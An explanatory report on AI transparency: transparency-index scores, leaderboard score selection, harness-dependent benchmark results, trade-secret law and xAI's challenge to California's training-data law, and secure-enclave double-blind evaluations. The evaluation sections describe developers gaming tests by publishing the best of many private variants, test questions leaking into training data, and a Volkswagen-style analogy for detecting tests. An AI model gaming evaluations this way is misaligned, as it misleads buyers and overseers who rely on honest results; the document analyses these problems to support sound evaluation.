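The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two people independently scored every answer and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and doing so raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort the company put into the exercise.

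| Company | Model | Score | Sells mainly to | Weights | Who wrote the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Businesses | Open | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Businesses | Closed | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Businesses | Open | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Both | Closed | Researchers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Both | Closed | Company |
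| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Businesses | Closed | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Both | Closed | Company |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 32 | Both | Open | Researchers |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Consumers | Open | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Both | Open | Researchers |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | Both | Closed | Researchers |
| Midjourney | V7 | 14 | Consumers | Closed | Researchers |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Both | Closed | Researchers |

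Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use the model, 26% for computing power and 29% for the model's impact. They scored much higher on usage rules (69%) and on protections for customers who build on the model (75%). A buyer can therefore usually find a company's usage rules but not a description of its training data.

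Companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for those that also sell to consumers and 23 for those that sell mainly to consumers. Developers of open-weight models averaged 50, compared with 35 for other developers. American companies averaged 43, and companies from elsewhere averaged 36.

IBM accounts for much of this. Without it, the open-weight average drops to 39 and the American average to 37, so openness and region explain very little. But companies that sell to businesses would still average 59. All four of them wrote their own reports, but that alone doesn't explain their higher average, because the other three companies that did so averaged only 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of the model's risks and therefore ask for more information. That is plausible, though four companies are a small group.

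The index measures how much a company discloses, so a high score is not evidence that a system is safe. A company gets a point for publishing a risk evaluation whether the results are good or terrible. It can even earn a point for energy use by stating that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does. IBM scored 95, so a buyer has plenty to read about Granite, but Midjourney scored 14 and discloses very little.

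### Why the average fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, and Stanford HAI announced that transparency was in decline. Most of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covered 14 developers, and only nine of them were in the 2025 edition. The published scores allow a rough breakdown:

| Reason for the fall | Points |
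| --- | --- |
| Five companies left, with an average in the low sixties | About 3 |
| Four companies joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), with an average of 21.5 | About 8.5 |
| The nine remaining companies scored lower | About 6 |

Even those last 6 points may not reflect a real decline, because the questions changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators as they were, wrote 55 new ones, and altered the rest, often to make them stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

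Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. The other seven companies' scores rose slightly on average, because IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. Mistral didn't write its own 2025 report, so the researchers wrote it. Its flagship had also changed from an open-weight model to a closed one.

The best evidence of a decline is information that companies stopped publishing. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither gave the equivalent information in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some important companies clearly became more secretive, but the 17-point fall greatly exaggerates the change across the industry.

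The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Wan and colleagues' paper appeared in a journal in 2026, but the scores describe models from 2025. An assessor can use the 100 indicators as questions about a current model, but shouldn't assume that its developer would get the same score today.

### Publishing the best of many results

An accurate score can still mislead if the company tried many times and published only its best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which visitors compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

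P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 50 points means that voters prefer A about 57% of the time.

Companies could test unreleased variants of a model on the Arena under anonymous names and keep the scores private. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic labs.

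Each measured score is the variant's true score plus some random error, since it depends on who happened to vote. A company that picks the highest of N measured scores tends to pick one with a lucky error:

E[max(R̂₁, …, R̂_N)] > E[R̂_k]

Here R̂_k is the measured score of any one variant. To observe this effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. The margin of error on each score was about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With errors of that size, the best of two identical models would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. A 22-point lead means winning 53% of votes instead of 50%, a small difference in quality that can still move a model several places up a crowded leaderboard.

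LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, so the experiment showed only ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes only its best score. LMArena calculated that the advantage would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink towards zero as people voted on the released model.

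Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their results were less convincing. One passage puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants, and another puts it at about 50 points for 20. LMArena pointed out that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, a setting the researchers chose themselves. LMArena's estimate of 11 points is a better guide to the effect of luck alone.

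Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the best one can produce a model that voters truly prefer. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059. LMArena thinks it is good if the leaderboard helps companies find their best model, which is reasonable as long as the company then releases the model it tested. According to TNW, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version instead of the public one. A company may also learn from repeated testing what Arena voters like, which may not be what a hospital wants from a chatbot.

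Neither side was neutral. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

The rules have since become stricter. Under the April 2026 policy of Arena (2026), as the leaderboard is now called, companies may still test several variants privately. But if a company tested a model anonymously before release, its score is preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. Companies that want an early listing must also confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release. These new votes should remove most of the luck, but the private scores remain unpublished, so readers still don't know how many variants a company tried. The same problem affects any benchmark that a company runs on its own computers, where nobody collects new votes afterwards.

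### One model, two scores

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended mostly on its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model writes notes to itself and chooses which to carry forward. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

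| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best score in the standard harness by 34 points. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the standard run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

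In November, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A buyer who saw only the 100% would reasonably conclude that the model had mastered the test, even though it fell about 30 points short of a perfect score in the standard harness.

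Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and the adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. TNW notes that any software developer can use those features. Buyers can give weight to the higher score if their product will use them. Otherwise, they should expect something closer to the lower score.

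Readers should not compare scores from different harnesses. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had run in the standard harness. TNW admits that it made this mistake. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### A checklist, applied to GPT-6.2

OpenAI published one system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card section by section, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes what each model is for. The table lists what a usable disclosure contains and what a buyer should look for in this card. The buyer should ask the seller about anything they can't find there.

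| A usable disclosure gives | What to look for in the GPT-6.2 card |
| --- | --- |
| The exact model and version behind each result | The card covers two models. OpenAI recommends Sol for everyday work, so a buyer of Sol needs Sol's results, not Astra's. |
| Who designed each test, and how many questions and attempts it had | Check the hallucination tests first, because the card for GPT-6 Astra left out the number of questions in one of them. |
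| The harness, tools and reasoning effort, with the same setup for every model compared | On ARC-AGI-3, the harness alone moves Astra's score from 70.3% to 100%. |
| Whether the safeguards were on | The card has separate sections on safeguards and jailbreaks. Match each result to the protections the buyer will actually have. |
| The risks the company considered, including poor results | The assessment of severe risks covers biological threats, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A hospital worried about wrong doses needs other evidence. |
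| The main sources of training data, and any overlap with the tests | Expect to have to ask. For o3 in 2025, OpenAI earned one of the 12 points for how it acquired its data and none of the five for the data's properties. |
| The date, and a record of later changes | Save a copy. OpenAI changed five figures on the GPT-6 Astra launch page after publishing it. |

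## Testing a claim of trade secrecy

A company that won't answer one of those questions often calls the information "proprietary". The word shows only that the company would rather not share it. "Trade secret" has a legal definition, so an outsider can check a refusal against it.

### What the law protects

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main US federal statute, information must meet two conditions to be a trade secret. Its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have independent economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. California's own statute is very similar. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has three conditions:

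- People who normally deal with this kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person in lawful control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A combination of public facts can qualify as a trade secret under either law. Anyone can download court judgments, but rivals may not know that a developer found them unusually useful and gave them ten times their natural share of the training data. Neither law stops a rival from discovering the same thing independently.

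Both laws require only reasonable secrecy, so a company can show a secret to a customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement and keep its legal protection. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason not to publish something but a poor reason to withhold it from everyone. Trade secret law also gives companies no general right to refuse disclosure. The EU directive leaves in force any law that requires a company to disclose secrets to the public or the authorities in the public interest.

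A company doesn't need a trade secret to refuse a private buyer's request for information, because it usually has no legal duty to answer. The buyer can press for an answer by refusing to buy without one. The buyer can also use the legal test for a trade secret to check whether the company's explanation makes sense.

### Six things companies withhold

| Item | Would a rival gain from it? | Strength of the claim |
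| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | Yes. A rival with a copy could run the model without paying to train it. | Very strong for a closed model, none for published weights |
| Training data sources | Broad categories help little. Unusual sources, the mixture and the cleaning methods can help a lot. | Strong for the recipe, weak for the categories |
| Computing power | A detailed breakdown reveals something about method. A rough total reveals mainly the budget. | Moderate for the breakdown, weak for the total |
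| System prompts (the product's standing instructions) | Sometimes, but users can often coax a chatbot into revealing them. | Weak to moderate |
| Safety test results | Unpublished questions and methods can be valuable. A failure rate seldom is. | Strong for the test itself, weak for the score |
| Incident records | The number and type of failures reveal little about how to build a model. | Weak, although customers' details need protection for other reasons |

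These judgements are about typical cases, and the facts of a particular case can change them. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since 2024, and xAI put Grok's online in 2025. Neither could now claim those prompts as secrets, but a small company whose whole product is a carefully written prompt might have a reasonable claim. AI21 Labs can't claim that the amount of training data it disclosed in 2024 is secret, but it can keep the figure for a later model secret.

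The legal test is most useful for small omissions. For example, GPT-6 Astra's system card leaves out the number of hallucination questions, which would be almost useless to a rival but which a buyer needs to judge the score.

### Commercial value, security and embarrassment

Trade secret law covers only the first of three common reasons for withholding information, which is that rivals would profit from it.

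Security can be a good reason to withhold information even when the information has no commercial value. For example, the exact threshold at which a filter blocks a question about pathogens may be worthless to a competitor but useful to an attacker. A company that gives this reason should be able to describe the attack it fears, and the concern should ease once the company has fixed the weakness.

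The third reason is embarrassment or fear of being sued. A company may well make more money by hiding a failure rate from customers, but American courts usually look at the information's value to competitors. The law can protect a record of failed experiments, because such a record could save a rival from repeating them. That protection might cover notes on which safety training methods didn't work, but it would hardly cover the fact that the finished model gave wrong doses in 2% of tests. The EU directive gives companies slightly more room to argue for secrecy, because its preamble describes commercial value partly in terms of harm to the owner's business or financial interests.

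A list of training data sources could help a rival, but it could also help an author prove infringement. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that in November 2026 two publishers and a group of authors filed three lawsuits alleging that the companies behind Grok had trained it on pirated books. The legal risk would give xAI a reason to keep its sources secret even if no rival cared about them, though the lawsuits don't show why it does so. An outsider can rarely prove which motive matters more, so it is more productive to ask for a version of the information that leaves out whatever rivals could use.

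### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

The fullest public test of such a claim is a lawsuit over California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022 and available to Californians, including free ones. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the law lists 12 topics:

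- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are allowed if the dataset keeps changing
- the types of data
- whether the data includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
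- any cleaning or processing, and the reason for it
- when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
- when it first used the data
- whether it used synthetic data

The law exempts systems used solely for security, flying aircraft or national defence. It has no penalty of its own, but Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

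xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk that develops Grok, sued the attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a limited summary that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. It then asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

#### The property argument

The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. xAI argues in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are private property. According to xAI, a trade secret depends on the right to exclude others, so forced publication destroys it, and California offers no compensation.

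In its motion, xAI argues in detail that it keeps the information secret. It says staff sign confidentiality terms, can open only the datasets they need, and lose access when a project ends, and that it runs simulated security breaches. To show why the information is valuable, xAI gives the example of legal data. Most developers would collect judgments from the courts' own websites, but one that also used Justia, a free legal site, might train a better model. Competitors who learned this could immediately do the same.

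The Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) helps both sides. It held that trade secrets can be property, but that the owner's reasonable expectations matter. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had a claim for data it gave the government while a statute promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted later, knowing that officials could disclose it. By that reasoning, xAI's claim is stronger for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which it released before Newsom signed AB 2013, than for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which it released in 2025.

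xAI also cites a 2002 ruling against a Massachusetts law on cigarettes, under which manufacturers had to list each brand's added ingredients in order of quantity and the state could publish the lists. That is an awkward precedent for California's supporters, who compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label. The comparison still favours California to some extent, because AB 2013 doesn't ask how much of each source went into the model, and the proportions are closer to the recipe.

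#### The free speech and vagueness arguments

The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as to speak, and xAI argues that AB 2013 violates it by compelling the company to publish statements. The outcome depends largely on which test the court applies.

| Test | What California has to show | Who favours it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a rule closely fitted to it | xAI |
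| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest, which the rule directly advances without going further than necessary | The district court |
| The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case | A factual, uncontroversial disclosure that serves a legitimate interest without an undue burden | California's supporters on appeal |

xAI contends that the law fails any of them because consumers care how a model performs, not what it was trained on. Only competitors, it argues, have the expertise to use the information. But researchers, journalists and a hospital's technical staff have that expertise too. xAI adds that its model cards already give consumers what they need, although it tied for last place in the 2025 transparency index.

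Finally, xAI argues that AB 2013 is too vague to obey. The law doesn't define "dataset", and xAI says it can't tell whether a high-level summary means 100 words or 100 pages. The complaint is fair, because the law lists 12 topics but doesn't limit the summary to them.

#### The ruling of March 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement, partly because California had declined to rule it out. But he found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win on any of its three claims.

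The property claim failed for lack of detail. Courts in the region require a company to identify its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field. xAI had described what AI companies in general might keep secret, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It also conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". The example about Justia has the same weakness, because the motion never states that xAI used the site.

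On free speech, Bernal decided the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from training data. But he thought there was too little evidence to show whether the law went further than necessary, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim. On vagueness, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

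This ruling leaves open whether training data can be a trade secret. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes the judge as accepting that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". xAI lost at this stage because it didn't say what its secret was. It could have tried to do so in a sealed filing, which courts often allow in trade secret cases, so it's fair to count the lack of detail against it.

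#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its opening brief argued that California had offered the district court only one interest, "consumer curiosity", which Bernal himself had considered insufficient, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports. According to xAI, he then refused the injunction on speculation that California might find better evidence later. This is probably xAI's best argument, since the state normally has to justify a rule that burdens speech. In its reply brief, xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect.

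California answered that the summaries contain facts that help people choose a product, which it called "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). It also argued that xAI still hadn't named any secret it would have to publish.

Several groups filed briefs supporting the law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit writing for itself and 28 scholars and organisations, pointed out that the law doesn't require developers to disclose datasets, source code or algorithms. It listed people with practical reasons to read a summary, such as parents, artists, financial advisers and purchasing staff in regulated industries. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), joined by AI researchers and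 another organisation, argued that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions that inflate a model's scores. These are better reasons than curiosity, but a summary that mentions only "publicly available data" would reveal none of the problems CAIDP described.

In its motion, xAI claims secrecy for information about which data it chose and how it prepared that data. A company can keep a list of books secret without owning the books, so CAIDP's web page about the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, goes too far when it states that xAI claims other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own proprietary information.

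The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. California's position is weak on this point because the state describes the law as modest but has never ruled out action against xAI over the short summary the company has already posted. If the state confirmed that such a summary was enough, xAI would lose most of its case, but the law would also become much less useful to readers.

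The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers must comply in the meantime, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, so even a win for xAI might not settle whether the law is constitutional.

The judges' reasoning may matter more than the result. If they apply strict scrutiny, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including New York's and Illinois's AI safety laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Opponents of the suit told Transformer they expect xAI to lose. A mixed result is also possible. On 9 November the same court let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, as Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses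 Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports.

### What rivals published under the same law

OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. Sokhansanj describes both as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. OpenAI divides its data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says collection began around 2018. It describes its systems together, so a buyer can't tell from the summary whether GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra had different training data. xAI also lists broad groups in its summary, including public internet data and third-party material.

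xAI, which went to court, and a company that complied therefore published similar kinds of information. This weakens xAI's claim that the law will destroy its secrets, at least if California accepts such summaries. It also weakens California's claim that the law lets consumers compare products, because the two summaries use much the same broad categories. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on their drawings. A summary might give the illustrator a source and a collection period to investigate, but the law doesn't require a searchable list of works.

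Even a court order doesn't guarantee a complete list of training material. In a copyright case in September 2026, Meta identified nine magazine issues from a 17-year period that it had used for training, and the judge called the idea that it had used only nine "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

### What the public gets and what regulators get

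AB 2013 makes everything it covers public. California's SB 53, a law on the risks of the most powerful models, and the EU's AI Act give the public limited information and the authorities more.

| | AB 2013 | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it covers | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of general-purpose models sold or offered in the EU |
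| What the public gets | Training data summary | A report on each new model and, from the larger developers, a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Training data summary on an official template |
| What only the authorities get | Nothing more | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from the larger developers' internal use of their models | Technical documentation on request, including computing power, and serious incident reports for the most capable models |
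| Protection for secrets | No redaction rule | Redactions, with reasons | A summary designed to protect secrets, and a duty of confidentiality on officials |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| Enforcement | Probably the attorney general, under the Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | The European Commission since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

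SB 53 lets a company redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving away the secret, and keep the original for five years. This is a good model for private negotiations too, because a labelled gap shows the reader that something is missing and what reason the company gives. An investigator can later check that reason against the original. However, the rule doesn't require a company to explain the absence of details it never put in the document.

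The EU's template is more specific about web data than AB 2013. Developers must list the top 10% of the domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content, although smaller companies can list fewer. They give the amount of text only in very broad bands, and they don't have to reveal how they mixed the sources. An assessor in California should therefore look for the company's European summary, because the company can't credibly claim that a domain name it has already published there is a secret.

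Confidential disclosure to a regulator protects real secrets better than publication does, but a buyer who can't see what the regulator saw has to rely on the regulator's skill, independence and willingness to act. A buyer can reasonably ask the company whether a regulator has received the missing information, though receiving it doesn't mean the regulator has approved the system.

### Staff who know the answer

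xAI's confidentiality terms help it show that it has taken reasonable measures to keep its information secret, but they also bind the people who know most about its systems. According to xAI's motion, those terms and its confidentiality policy treat every part of the development process as non-public. Outside evaluators often sign similar agreements and have to negotiate what they may publish.

Some agreements have gone beyond protecting trade secrets, such as training methods, to protect the developer's reputation. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the clause and released former employees from it.

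The law makes exceptions for whistleblowers. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person isn't liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An employer that leaves this exception out of its confidentiality agreement with an employee can't claim extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act.

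SB 53 adds protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office runs a confidential reporting tool.

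These protections leave gaps. An engineer who reports that a hospital chatbot gives wrong doses slightly more often than its developer admits may not be describing a catastrophic risk, or even an illegal act. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer only if they reasonably believed that the company was breaking a law or regulation. Most of these rules also protect reports to officials far more clearly than reports to customers or the press. A lack of staff complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system has no hidden faults. A buyer can ask to see the developer's standard confidentiality agreement for employees, which is unlikely to be secret because every new employee reads it.

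### The best case for secrecy and the best reply

Finding good training data is expensive, and competitors can easily copy it once it is disclosed. If a developer spends a year discovering which sources improve medical answers and must then publish them, the next developer has less reason to do such work. Disclosing some information would also help people misuse a model. And a company that loses a secret may have no practical remedy, because it is hard to prove who used the information. In June 2026 a judge finally dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

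These are strong reasons to protect recipes, parameters and details that would help an attacker, but much weaker reasons to withhold failure rates, test sizes or the fact that a model was trained on customers' conversations. The best response is to separate the details that would help a competitor from the facts that a user needs, and to show the remaining sensitive material to a few people who are bound to keep it confidential. IBM came first in the transparency index and still sells Granite, so a company that refuses to disclose should have to explain what it would lose. IBM's example doesn't prove that disclosure is harmless, because a company competing mainly on the quality of its model might lose more.

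### Questions for a company that refuses

1. Which exact item are you withholding? "Our training data" is too broad, but "the proportions of our licensed medical sources" is a claim that someone can assess.
2. Is the reason commercial value, security, privacy or a legal dispute? Each calls for a different solution.
3. What could a competitor do with this item that it can't do now?
4. Have you, or anyone else, already published it, for instance in an older system card or a European training data summary?
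5. Who has access to it today? If hundreds of contractors and several customers have seen it, ask what makes one more confidential reader dangerous.
6. Can you give a range, a category, a total or a redacted copy instead?
7. Will you show the full version to our expert under a confidentiality agreement, or to an independent reviewer?
8. Has a regulator received it, and on what date?
9. When will the reason expire? A filter weakness may need protection only until the company has fixed it.
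10. Will you state in the contract that the withheld material contains nothing that contradicts your published claims?

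## Testing a system while both sides keep their secrets

Developers usually refuse to hand over the model itself, even if they will show an expert their documents. The evaluator also needs to keep its test questions secret, because any questions the developer sees may end up in its next model's training data and spoil the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models.

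Testing through the developer's API protects the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's, because the model stays on the company's servers and the test questions arrive there as readable text. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't keep that text, but an evaluator can't easily check whether they do. The designers of the ARC-AGI puzzles therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and did not expose their fully private set to it.

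### What each side needs from the other

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that an evaluation has to protect both sides, and they define the conflict with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the evaluator's private information and what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both pairs overlap:

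P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The parameters are the obvious example of the first overlap. The second is less obvious because a developer rarely needs to know the evaluator's questions. It does need assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and the easiest way to get that is to watch the testing, which reveals the questions.

Evaluators may also want to hide their methods so that developers can't game the tests. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen scandal, where the cars' software recognised the American emissions test from signs such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the machine that runs the model.

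When test questions are secret, other experts can't check them, so a badly designed test may go unnoticed. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that tests on less sensitive subjects could be more open. Secrecy also stops the developer from helping. After an early audit by METR, an evaluation organisation then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Secrecy still seems justified for a test that produces a score, but less so for an open-ended search for faults.

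### How a test in a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs a computation without letting the machine's owner, such as a cloud company, see or alter it. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that the owner can't read. The chip also holds a permanent secret key for signing statements, and its manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signatures.

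The procedure below combines the designs of Trask and colleagues and of Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*.

1. **Agreement.** The two sides agree on the software that will run and the results that will come out. They can exchange a dummy model and dummy questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
2. **Start-up.** As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes.
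3. **Attestation.** The chip signs the fingerprints, together with a new public key created inside the enclave. Each side checks the signature, makes sure that the statement is recent, and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it approved.
4. **Loading.** The developer encrypts the model and the evaluator encrypts the questions, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
5. **Execution.** The enclave runs the questions through the model.
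6. **Release.** Only the agreed results leave the enclave. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, a signed statement links them to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and goes into a public log. The enclave then shuts down and its memory is gone.

The evaluator sees the results of running the parameters but not the parameters themselves, which removes the overlap between P_M and R_E. But a fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same fingerprint.

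The developer may also keep the code that runs its model secret, because that code can reveal the model's design. But an evaluator who can't read the code can't tell whether it copies the test questions and sends them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, while the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would allow adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection.

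### The Gemini pilots

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, which used nothing secret. In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and UK AISI to run GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

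In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The framework, Double-Blind Evaluation (DBE), uses OpenMined's PySyft software to manage the submission and approval of code. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and two organisations tested it:

- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.
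- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

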